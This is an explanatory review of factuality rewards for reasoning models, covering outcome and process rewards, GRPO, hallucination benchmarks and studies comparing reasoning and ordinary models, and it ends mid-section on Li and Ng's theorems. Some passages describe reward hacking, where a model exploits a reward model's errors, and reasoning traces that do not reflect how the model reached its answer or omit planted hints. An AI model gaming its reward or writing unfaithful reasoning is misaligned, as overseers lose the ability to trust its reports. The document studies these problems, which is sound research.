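# Factuality rewards for reasoning models: keeping intermediate steps accurate during reinforcement learning

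## What is a slow-thinking model, and what is it rewarded for?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A slow-thinking model, or reasoning model, is a language model that has learned to write a long chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "slow thinking" for models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose long traces come largely from reinforcement learning. These models do well at mathematics and programming, but they also hallucinate, which means they present false or unsupported statements as fact. Hallucinations can appear in both the trace and the answer.

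In reinforcement learning, the model writes many outputs, a program or another model scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. For reasoning tasks, the score usually depends only on the final answer. Researchers have begun to apply a factuality reward to the trace, which measures how many of its factual claims are supported by a chosen standard of truth, such as a set of Wikipedia passages.

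### Training on the answer

The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually detailed recipe for such a model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first experiment, R1-Zero, started from a base model that had skipped the usual stage of imitating worked examples. A prompt template told the model to put its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of tags. The reward gave equal weight to following this format and to answering correctly. Checking the answers required no human judge. For a mathematics problem, the model put its result in a fixed place, such as a box, and a simple rule compared it with the known solution. For a programming problem, a compiler ran the code against test cases.

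The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek left the reasoning unconstrained because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. During training, the model's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew longer, although length was not rewarded, and it began checking its own work and trying other approaches.

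When DeepSeek trained R1, the model that followed, it added a small reward for keeping the trace in one language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese. For general requests, it also added learned models of human preference. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, while the safety model scored the whole response, including the trace, to catch harmful content. The rewards that applied to the trace therefore covered its language and safety, but none checked whether its statements were true.

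An outcome reward is a training score that depends only on whether the final answer is right. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) writes the common version as R(y) = 1 if the output y ends in a correct answer and R(y) = 0 otherwise. The average reward is then the probability that the model answers correctly, and training can raise that probability through any reasoning that leads to a correct answer. Ren and colleagues describe this as treating the reasoning process as a black box.

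### From rewards to advantages

A reward of 1 is more informative on a hard question, where success is rare, than on an easy one, where almost every attempt earns it. Training algorithms therefore compare the reward with a baseline, the reward the model was expected to get. The result is the advantage, a signed number that sets how strongly training makes a token more or less likely. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model of about the same size to estimate the baseline, which takes a lot of memory and compute. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs less of both. DeepSeek later used GRPO for R1.

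GRPO takes its baseline from the model's other attempts at the same question. It samples a group of rollouts, a rollout being one complete output with trace and answer together. R1-Zero's training used 16 per question. Each rollout gets its reward, and its advantage is

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

With an outcome reward, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, A. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive A and lowers that of tokens with a negative A. To keep the steps small, the objective clips the credit that a single change in probability can earn and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

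If all the rollouts in a group are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a later variant called DAPO, which keeps the same advantage formula but only uses groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

In an invented example, the question is "What is the capital of the country where Marie Curie was born?", the reference answer is "Warsaw", and the model produces four rollouts.

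| Rollout | Claims in the trace | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Curie was born in Kraków (false); Kraków is in Poland (true); Poland's capital is Warsaw (true) | Warsaw | 1 | +1 |
| B | Curie was born in Warsaw (true); Warsaw is in Poland (true); Poland's capital is Warsaw (true) | Warsaw | 1 | +1 |
| C | Curie was born in Warsaw (true); Warsaw then belonged to the Russian Empire (true); the empire's capital was St Petersburg (true) | St Petersburg | 0 | −1 |
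| D | Curie was born in Paris (false); Paris is in France (true); France's capital is Paris (true) | Paris | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so A and B get +1 and C and D get −1. (This treats the four rewards as a whole population. The sample formula, which divides by three instead of four, gives ±0.87 with the same signs.) Rollout C contains no false claim, but it gets −1 because it answers for the year of Curie's birth, when there was no independent Poland, and the key accepts only the modern reading. An answer checker gives the same reward to A and B, and the same reward to C and D, so the false claim about Kraków gets the same +1 as the true claims around it.

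### Process supervision in mathematics: a short history

The alternative to an outcome reward is a process reward, which scores the model's intermediate steps during training. Researchers developed the idea on mathematics problems before anyone applied it to facts about the world. The work from 2022 to 2024 used models far behind current ones, but it supplied the vocabulary and much of the argument.

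An outcome reward model takes a question and a solution and estimates the probability that the final answer is right. A process reward model takes the question and the solution up to a given step and estimates the probability that this step is right. Both are learned, so both can be wrong, unlike a rule that compares the number in the answer box with the reference answer.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first full comparison of the two kinds of feedback, on grade-school word problems. Human annotators marked the first major mistake in each model-written solution. The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with a right answer contained at least one wrong step, which they called the trace error. Without a reward model, final-answer error was similar, at 23.5%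 for outcome-based training and 22.3% for process-based training. Trace error differed more. The best figure they quote for reinforcement learning directly on final answers was 12.4%, compared with 3.8% for their best process-based reinforcement learning.

That gap is uncertain because the annotators disagreed considerably, and the ranges behind the two figures, 2.1 to 22.8% and 0.5 to 7.1%, overlap. The 12.4% also comes from a model whose only worked solutions were five examples in its prompt. A model trained first to imitate human-written solutions and then on final answers had a trace error of 3.7% when an outcome reward model picked the best of its samples. Good steps can therefore come from good examples as well as from a reward on steps. Surprisingly, reward models trained only on final-answer labels agreed more with the human step labels than with their own training labels, though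 Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be peculiar to their dataset.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, extended the comparison to harder competition-style problems and used much more human labour, collecting 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. They used their reward models only to pick the best of many sampled solutions. On a 500-problem test, 78.2% of the process reward model's picks had the right answer, well ahead of the outcome reward model and a simple majority vote. On 234 fresh exam questions in science and mathematics, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority vote 61.3%. They also noted that answer checking counts a solution as correct even if it reaches the right answer by incorrect reasoning. They did not use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results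 leave open what happens when a model learns to produce solutions that a reward model scores highly.

Labels on that scale are expensive. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) is motivated by the difficulty of getting a correctness signal for each step, and later work has tried to generate the labels automatically. *DeepSeekMath* also included a process version of GRPO, which gives a reward at the end of every step and sets a token's advantage to the sum of the normalised rewards from that point on, so tokens in the same rollout can have different advantages.

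DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for either outcomes or steps in R1's reasoning training because of reward hacking, in which the model being trained over a long run finds outputs that score well with the reward model without being any better. Retraining the reward model to keep up would have required more computing and complicated the pipeline. The objection still applies in 2026. *VeriGate* (2026) says process reward models improve credit assignment, which means deciding which tokens a reward or penalty applies to, but warns that a model in training can exploit their systematic errors. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) raises a similar objection and replaces the learned reward model with programmatic checks on each step.

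Process supervision is still used in mathematics. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) gets its signal for each step from changes in the trained model's own beliefs, without a separate judge, and reports higher average accuracy and shorter outputs than GRPO with outcome rewards alone. These are the developers' own results, and the mathematics models they trained are small (1.5 and 7 billion parameters).

A reader can check a line of algebra against the line above it, but can't tell from rollout A alone that Curie was not born in Kraków. To score a factual claim like this, a verifier (the model or program that judges it) usually needs evidence from outside the trace. The trace-scoring methods of Ren and colleagues and of Li and Ng supply that evidence.

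### True, supported, and faithful to the computation

The literature on these rewards often uses "faithful" loosely, and the word hides three properties that can come apart.

A claim is true if it describes the world accurately. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) counts a claim as true only if it is literally true, so a claim that holds only within a tradition or belief system, such as one about the character of Libras, counts as false.

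Whether a claim is supported depends on the particular text used as evidence. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) instructs annotators to judge only whether the response accurately represents the source document, and to ignore whether the document is correct or trustworthy. Suppose the evidence for the Curie question were a single biographical page that wrongly gave her birthplace as Kraków. Rollout A's false claim would then be supported, and B's true one would contradict the evidence. If the page were accurate and covered her childhood but didn't mention the capital of Poland, "Poland's capital is Warsaw" would be true but unsupported.

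Trace faithfulness is how well the written trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. Every line of rollout B could be true and sourced, and the trace could still be unfaithful if the model would have answered "Warsaw" from the association with Curie's name whatever the trace contained. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested for this by inserting mistakes into a chain of thought, or paraphrasing it, and checking whether the answer changed. In rollout B, one could change the birthplace to Paris and let the model finish. If it still answered "Warsaw", that would suggest the answer didn't depend on that line. The study, which predates today's reasoning models, found that models relied heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others.

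Another common test plants a hint in the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, and checks whether the trace mentions the hint when the model switches to that option. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. But *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

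The same confusion arises with citations. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if it reflects the process that led to the answer. A factuality reward that compares claims with evidence measures only support. It promotes truth to the extent that the evidence is accurate and complete, but it does not test whether the reasoning trace reflects how the model reached its answer.

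### What the factuality benchmarks test

Four benchmarks recur in the experiments on factuality rewards, and they measure rather different things.

- SimpleQA, from Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, tests recall of obscure facts with 4,326 short questions that have one answer each, and a grader marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted.
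- TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, with 817 questions such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot.
- HalluQA, from Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models*, tests both misconceptions and factual knowledge with 450 adversarial questions in Chinese.
- HaluEval-QA, the question-answering part of a benchmark from Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, tests whether a model can recognise a plausible wrong answer that ChatGPT has made up.

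The easiest thing to miss is how each benchmark treats refusals. TruthfulQA counts "I don't know" as truthful, HalluQA counts it as a hallucination unless the question has no answer, and SimpleQA puts it in a separate category. A model that only learns to refuse more often will therefore tend to score better on TruthfulQA and worse on HalluQA, and give fewer incorrect answers on SimpleQA. In the 2024 SimpleQA results from Wei and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku declined to answer about three-quarters of the questions. It answered only 19.6% incorrectly, compared with 90.5% for GPT-4o mini, even though it also answered fewer correctly (5.1% compared with 8.6%).

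Scores on the same benchmark are not always comparable. In the original HaluEval-QA, the model sees one answer and must judge whether it contains a hallucination, whereas Li and Ng show it two answers and ask which is factual. On TruthfulQA, Li and Ng judge truthfulness with a fine-tuned model, while Ren and colleagues use ROUGE and BLEU, which measure overlap in wording with reference answers. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong labels, redundant questions and a bias toward certain topics in SimpleQA, and cut it to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*.

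A larger worry is that accuracy on short answers may not predict accuracy in long text such as a reasoning trace. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 models on the same factual questions, asked both alone and as part of a more complex query. The answers often did not match. A model could give Einstein's birth date correctly when asked only for that and get it wrong while writing about his life, and one wrong answer made the next more likely. None of the four benchmarks would detect such an error inside a trace, because they grade only the response to the question. On a SimpleQA-style test, rollouts A and B would both count as correct.

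## Do reasoning models state more false facts than other models?

Some reasoning models do state more false facts, but the size and direction of the difference depend on how developers trained the model and what the benchmark counts as an error. Nearly all the evidence comes from final answers, not reasoning traces. A reasoning model can score worse because it makes more false statements, declines fewer questions, or reaches its token limit before it answers, and papers often report all of these as hallucination.

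### Twelve models in six pairs

Li and Ng began their work on factuality rewards by comparing six pairs of models, each with an ordinary model and a related reasoning model. One pair was DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and another was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and QwQ-32B, which come from the same team. The other four paired smaller Qwen and Llama models with "R1-Distill" models of the same size, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning on 800,000 samples from R1.

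Li and Ng found that the reasoning models hallucinated much more on TruthfulQA, HaluEval-QA and HalluQA, and they titled the conference version of their paper *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*. The table gives the percentage of truthful or correct responses for three of the six pairs. It also includes OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which are in the paper's main results but not among the six pairs.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Source of the long reasoning | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
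|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | Worked examples and reinforcement learning | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Imitation of R1 | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitation of R1 | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | Reinforcement learning | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

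R1 did worse than V3 on all three benchmarks, which a change in refusals alone would probably not explain. If Li and Ng kept the benchmarks' original rules on refusals, a model that only refused less often would score lower on TruthfulQA and higher on HalluQA.

Li and Ng read R1's outputs for 200 randomly chosen HaluEval-QA questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not. Most of the errors came from a mistake in the intermediate reasoning. In the next largest group, the reasoning was correct but the final answer was wrong. Some traces contained reasoning that would have led to the right answer but continued to a wrong one, which Li and Ng call overthinking. The remaining cases included incomplete outputs and answers that did not match the reference. Li and Ng suggest that the outcome reward may be the cause, because it does not assess the intermediate steps.

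This study's evidence is limited because its sample contains only questions that R1 got wrong, and a long trace that ends in a wrong answer will usually contain an earlier mistake. Li and Ng did not examine the questions that R1 got right and V3 got wrong, so the study can't show whether R1's reasoning did more harm than good. The sample also leaves out rollouts like A in the Curie example, where a false step comes before a right answer and an outcome reward reinforces the false claim.

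### Does the comparison isolate reinforcement learning?

Li and Ng conclude that reinforcement learning for reasoning increases hallucination, but only two of their six model pairs test this. The R1-Distill models were trained to imitate R1's outputs and had no reinforcement learning of their own, but Li and Ng include them because they reason in a similar style. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 29.8 points lower on TruthfulQA than the model it was paired with, while R1 scored 7.8 points lower than its pair, so a large drop can occur without reinforcement learning.

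The paired models also differ in other ways. DeepSeek's R1 paper lists a mathematics-specialised version of Qwen2.5 as the starting point for the 7B distilled model, but Li and Ng compare that model with the general-purpose Instruct version. V3 is also an imperfect match for R1, because it is a finished assistant rather than the base model R1 was trained from. o1 beat GPT-4o on all three benchmarks, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much else differs between them.

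Random guessing would score about 50 on Li and Ng's two-answer version of HaluEval-QA, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6. Ignorance can't explain a score that low. Either the model usually chose the false answer, or many of its outputs contained no usable answer. If every unusable output counted as wrong and the rest were random guesses, about 77% of the outputs would have been unusable.

The paper's appendix does not show whether the distilled models' low scores came from false answers or unusable outputs. It gives the prompt, which asks for the reasoning in one pair of tags and the final answer in another, but it does not report how many outputs hit a length limit or failed to parse. Li and Ng give a response limit of 2,048 tokens for their training runs but do not state one for evaluation. Even the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored only 38.4, so something about the task or its scoring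 lowers scores for ordinary models too. Until someone counts the unusable outputs, the distilled models' HaluEval-QA scores are weak evidence that those models state more falsehoods.

### The same reward on different questions

A cleaner test keeps the reward fixed and changes the training questions. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *FARCA* as a baseline for their factuality method. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO, rewarding only the output format and the right answer. One run used 8,523 mathematics problems. The other added 2,000 knowledge questions to these, from datasets that require combining several facts from Wikipedia.

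| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | TruthfulQA | HalluQA | HaluEval-QA | SimpleQA (F1) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 30.41 | 16.44 | 23.56 | 1.33 | 32.20 |
| Answer-only reward, mathematics | 18.12 | 9.56 | 10.22 | 0.79 | 54.80 |
| Answer-only reward, mathematics and knowledge questions | 42.59 | 22.67 | 25.05 | 2.52 | 53.22 |

Training on mathematics alone cut the TruthfulQA score from 30.41 to 18.12. Training with the same reward on a mixture of mathematics and knowledge questions instead raised it to 42.59. Scores on the other hallucination benchmarks also fell with mathematics alone and rose with the mixture, although the gains on HaluEval-QA and SimpleQA were small. Both runs improved mathematics performance by a similar amount. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the TruthfulQA score went from 22.93 to 14.20 with mathematics alone and to 35.62 with the mixture.

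Neither reward depended on the reasoning, so the difference must come from the tasks. A model can solve a mathematics problem without recalling facts about the world, so rewarding the solution gives it no incentive to handle such facts accurately. When a question combines several facts, a false one will often lead to a wrong answer, so the outcome reward indirectly encourages accuracy. It doesn't penalize every false fact, though, since rollout A would still get full marks for "Warsaw".

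R1's reasoning training relied heavily on mathematics and programming, so the drop from V3 to R1 could come as much from the subject matter as from the kind of reward. In the test by Xie and colleagues, both models had only 3 billion parameters, and the mixed run had 23% more examples and so more training. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that an answer-only reward raises hallucination whatever the model trains on.

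### Losing the ability to say "I don't know"

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) studied how answer-only training affects refusals. They trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then tested them on questions with no answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The four trained models declined to answer between 1% and 16% of factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all the aliens are.

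One of their examples shows how this can put a falsehood into the trace. In the original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver must find the erased number from the average of the rest. Without the condition that the numbers start from 1, the problem has no unique answer. The trained model assumed there were 18 numbers, which the problem does not state, and confidently reached the answer 37.

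Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded "I don't know" on those. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the new versions, for example by removing a condition or making it vague. The change raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate from 8% to 85% on the word problems and from 9% to 99% on the factual questions. The 1.5B model's rate on the word problems rose only from 0% to 4%, and it needed a larger share of unanswerable training problems. Accuracy on solvable mathematics usually fell by 5 points or less, but it fell by 10 points on one small test.

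The reward still depended only on the answer, so this is a second case in which different training questions changed the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues tested answerable questions only in mathematics and some physics, so the 99% doesn't show whether the model had learned to recognise unanswerable factual questions or now declined nearly every factual question. Their refusal rates also don't measure how many false claims the traces contain.

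### Reasoning can help on recall questions

In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) got a different result for R1. They tested released models on SimpleQA and TriviaQA (17,944 questions, asked without reference passages). R1 scored higher than V3 on both, by 28.5% to 23.8% on SimpleQA and 79.0% to 76.8% on TriviaQA.

Accuracy varied with how developers had trained the reasoning models. Four had first imitated worked reasoning and then gone through reinforcement learning, and all four were more accurate than their non-reasoning counterparts on both benchmarks. Three had gone through reinforcement learning alone, and they mostly lost accuracy. The worst case, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. Five distilled models each lost between 0.4 and 9.6 points, averaged across the two benchmarks.

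Qwen3-32B can answer with or without a reasoning trace, so Yao and colleagues could test the same model both ways. The trace raised its accuracy from 5.8% to 6.7% on SimpleQA and from 61.1% to 65.1% on TriviaQA. The researchers think a long trace helps the model state relevant information it has learned before it answers.

R1 can beat V3 here and lose to it in Li and Ng's tests because the benchmarks measure different things. SimpleQA and TriviaQA test whether a model can recall a fact, while TruthfulQA and HaluEval-QA test whether it rejects a plausible falsehood. R1 might recall more facts and also accept more falsehoods. Yao and colleagues also report accuracy without separating wrong answers from refusals. A model that declines less often can give more right answers and more wrong ones, so higher accuracy does not rule out more hallucination.

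Some of the losses in the other two groups may not be false statements, because a benchmark that records only accuracy marks a missing answer wrong, just like a confident false one. Yao and colleagues used a judge model to check wrong outputs for loops in which the model kept repeating the same flawed idea. They found loops in 17.8% of wrong SimpleQA outputs from DeepMath-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, and in 5.6% of those from a model with both stages of training. In one example, DeepMath-Zero repeated an invented line of television dialogue and never gave an answer.

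Yao and colleagues argue that incomplete training also makes a model's confidence a less reliable guide to whether it is right. They asked each question ten times and compared how often a model repeated an answer with how often that answer was right. The two matched less well in the distilled models and the reinforcement-only model they tested, and better in a model trained with both stages. Their second test, which tries to predict from a model's internal activity whether it will answer correctly, looks unreliable because nine of the ten accuracies they report for it are identical to the models' ordinary TriviaQA scores. This may be a copying error.

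The grouping by training method is suggestive at best, because Yao and colleagues did not train the models and could not control the training data. DeepMath-Zero is named after a mathematics dataset, and its 20.1-point loss on TriviaQA would also fit the mathematics-only result from Xie and colleagues. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, and a dispute over whether this holds for models that had the full training. It relies on Yao and colleagues for that distinction, so it isn't independent support.

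Training a model to imitate reasoning traces doesn't always reduce accuracy, either. In *Follow the Path*, first released in 2025 as *Scaling Reasoning can Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas fine-tuned eight models on 3,900 traces. Larger reasoning models wrote these traces with the help of relevant paths through a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts). Across six benchmarks with 23,900 questions, the fine-tuned models beat the originals by 6 to 14 percentage points when each model had several attempts at each question.

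*Follow the Path* (2025) reports larger relative gains for smaller models in its single-attempt results. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters improved from 13.5% to 20.9% on one benchmark, while the 32-billion-parameter model gained less. QwQ-32B beat Qwen2.5-32B on five of the six benchmarks, including SimpleQA, where it scored 9.7% to Qwen's 8.7%. But Li and Ng had found that QwQ-32B hallucinated more than its Qwen2.5 counterpart, so the answer for QwQ, as for R1, depends on the benchmark.

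These benchmarks mostly ask for short answers. Reasoning models may do worse when they have to write at length. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports that they hallucinate substantially more than ordinary models on long-form benchmarks.

### Does more thinking produce more false answers?

Comparisons between models mix the effects of training with the effects of writing a long trace. Many current models let the user set how long they think, so researchers can vary the trace length without changing the model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) did this with 14 reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models had no search tools, and the researchers counted right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

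For most models, more thinking brought little or no consistent gain in accuracy and often led to more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, by more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and by 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Of gpt-oss-20b's new errors, 95% were on questions it had declined to answer when it thought less. Two models made fewer errors with more thinking, but mostly because they declined more often. With more thinking, Grok-3 mini declined to answer 93.1% of the SimpleQA questions it no longer got wrong.

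The traces suggest one reason why a model goes from declining to answering. When gpt-oss-20b was asked at high effort when a researcher received an honour, it began with "maybe in 2005". It then wrote about checking the person's CV and a list of recipients, neither of which it could open, and became fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They also found that on SimpleQA, the eventual wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. A larger share of the high-effort trace therefore came after the wrong guess, and the model often returned to that guess with invented supporting details.

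Zhao and colleagues attribute the flat accuracy to the fact that many obscure facts, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be worked out from the question. Extra thinking can only process what the model already stores. This doesn't conflict with the gain Yao and colleagues found when they turned on Qwen3's reasoning, because a reasoning trace may help a model retrieve a fact it already has. Zhao and colleagues also note that some thinking can still be better than none, but that the benefit levels off with more thinking.

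Hallucination rates depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues told most models to answer only when sure, but removed that instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because both declined more than 80% of the questions when given it. GPT-5 mini's rate is therefore not directly comparable with GPT-5's.

OpenAI reported in April 2025 that o3 hallucinated more than the earlier o1, which helped prompt the study by Yao and colleagues. The 2026 results for newer models are mixed. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on invented terms and entities, found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models than in others. The reasoning models were more likely to decline when asked whether something existed, but did substantially worse when asked for details such as a meaning, date or place. A larger reasoning budget did not increase hallucination, and gpt-oss-20b hallucinated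 less at medium effort than at low. At medium and high effort, however, its traces often exceeded the token limit, a problem that may also affect the HaluEval-QA scores.

*HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on an artificial grid world in which the researchers know every fact. GPT-5.5 had an error rate of 4.8% with reasoning off, 5.0% at low and medium effort, and 4.8% at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 7.2% without thinking to 8.1% at its maximum setting. Most of that increase came from questions about causes, where its error rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1%. These results suggest that turning reasoning on need not change the error rate much in recent models, but they can't show whether it leads to more mistakes about the real world.

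### Counting false claims inside the trace

The comparisons above score the response to a question. Counting false statements in the trace is a different task, and the trace's length complicates it. Suppose an ordinary model makes 3 factual claims in its reply, a reasoning model makes 40 in its trace, and both are wrong about 5% of the time. The reasoning model then states an average of 2 false facts per question and the ordinary model 0.15, even though their error rates per claim are the same. A fair comparison needs the error rate per claim as well as the total number of errors.

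In *Can You Trust What I Think?*, Xu asked reasoning models to write biographies, then split both the reasoning traces and the finished biographies into atomic facts, which are claims a reader could check one at a time. Xu removed the parts of the traces that were only planning, labelled the remaining claims by how certain the model sounded, and matched facts in the biographies to the reasoning behind them.

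Researchers could test whether outcome rewards promote false steps by applying the same kind of analysis to one model before and after answer-only training, looking only at rollouts that reach the right answer. This would provide an equivalent, for factual questions, of the trace error that Uesato and colleagues measured in mathematics. Li and Ng's study of 200 errors can't provide it because the study starts from wrong answers.

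## Why does a reward for the right answer leave false steps uncorrected?

In the Curie example, the false claim about Kraków received +1 and the true claims in rollout C received −1. But that is one group of four rollouts, and training uses many thousands of groups. If false statements usually led to wrong answers, they would receive more negative advantages than positive ones over the course of training and become rarer without anyone checking them. The effect depends on how much a false step lowers the chance of a right answer, and some false steps barely lower it.

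### When repeated sampling removes a false step

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, make the best case that answer-only training improves reasoning by itself. Let α be the probability of a right answer after sound reasoning, β the probability after unsound reasoning, and p the current share of rollouts with sound reasoning. In a large group, the average GRPO advantages are

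sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is larger than β, training makes sound reasoning more likely and unsound reasoning less likely, although nobody has scored either. Wen and colleagues assume that α is larger, on the grounds that pretraining gives models strong logical habits.

The reward favors sound reasoning only to the extent that sound reasoning reaches the accepted answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Suppose half the rollouts reason soundly and 90% of those reach that answer. If 20% of the unsound rollouts also reach it, the average advantage is +0.70 for sound rollouts and −0.70 for unsound ones. If 85% do, the averages shrink to +0.08 and −0.08. At 90% both are zero, and above 90% the signs reverse.

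In the Curie group, one of the two traces without a false claim ends in the accepted answer (B but not C), and so does one of the two with a false claim (A but not D). So α and β are both one half, and there is no average pressure toward either kind of trace. The pressure on individual claims can differ, however. "Curie was born in Paris" leads to France and a wrong capital, so more sampling would tend to remove it. "Curie was born in Kraków" leads to Poland just as reliably as "Warsaw" does, so no number of extra rollouts will separate the two. The theorem classes a whole chain as sound or unsound, so it gives no guarantee about a particular error that leaves the answer unchanged.

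Guessing has the same effect, because a model that picks its answer independently of its reasoning also has α equal to β. *Gazal-R1* (2025) trained a medical model with GRPO on multiple-choice questions only, and reports that the answers were often guessable, so the model could reach the correct letter through factually wrong reasoning. *ContextRL* (2026), which trains models on images and text, includes a physics question about two pairs of magnets. The model described two south poles facing each other as a north and a south pole attracting, but it chose the correct option, so an answer checker would have given the output full marks.

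Wen and colleagues have evidence that their mechanism works in mathematics. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that other researchers had trained by rewarding only right answers. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of K attempts had both a right answer and sound reasoning. They used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning and checked its reliability by hand. The trained version solved more problems at every K up to 1,024.

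Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) seem to find the opposite in *FAPO*. Using a larger judge model, they found flawed reasoning in 20 to 40% of the right-answer solutions from three models. When they then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding only right answers, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its right-answer solutions with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%.

The two results are compatible. Suppose accuracy rises from 40% to 80% while the share of right answers reached through flawed reasoning stays at 30%. Sound solutions then rise from 28% to 56% of all rollouts, as Wen and colleagues would predict, and flawed solutions with right answers rise from 12% to 24%. We would expect roughly this pattern if training raised the probability of every right-answer rollout by the same factor. Training reduces flawed reasoning only when it leads to a wrong answer.

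The exact percentages depend on the judge. Ding and colleagues found that many models are too critical as judges, objecting to trivial faults such as an unsimplified fraction. Both studies also judged mathematical logic, and a wrong step in a derivation is probably more likely to spoil the answer than a wrong fact mentioned in passing.

Solutions with flawed reasoning but right answers can still help training. Ding and colleagues found these solutions most often on problems the model rarely solved. When they treated them as wrong from the start, early progress was slower, but later accuracy was higher. Their method therefore gives 1 for a sound solution, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer with flawed reasoning. A flawed solution scores above the group average when wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, and below it when sound solutions outnumber wrong answers. If a judge flagged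 the Kraków claim, the four Curie rewards would be 0, 1, −1 and −1. Rollout A would still get a positive advantage of +0.30, much smaller than B's +1.51.

Other attempts to grade mathematical reasoning also reduce the problem without removing it. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes "miracle steps", where a solution jumps to a recalled answer without a valid derivation. Training with rewards based on a rubric cut these cases from 175 to 50.

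### Li and Ng's three theorems

Li and Ng instead argue that a reward of 1 or 0 causes hallucination through noisy updates, forced exploration and confident wrong answers, and they give a theorem for each. The theorems describe real difficulties in training, but they explain less about hallucination than Li and Ng suggest.

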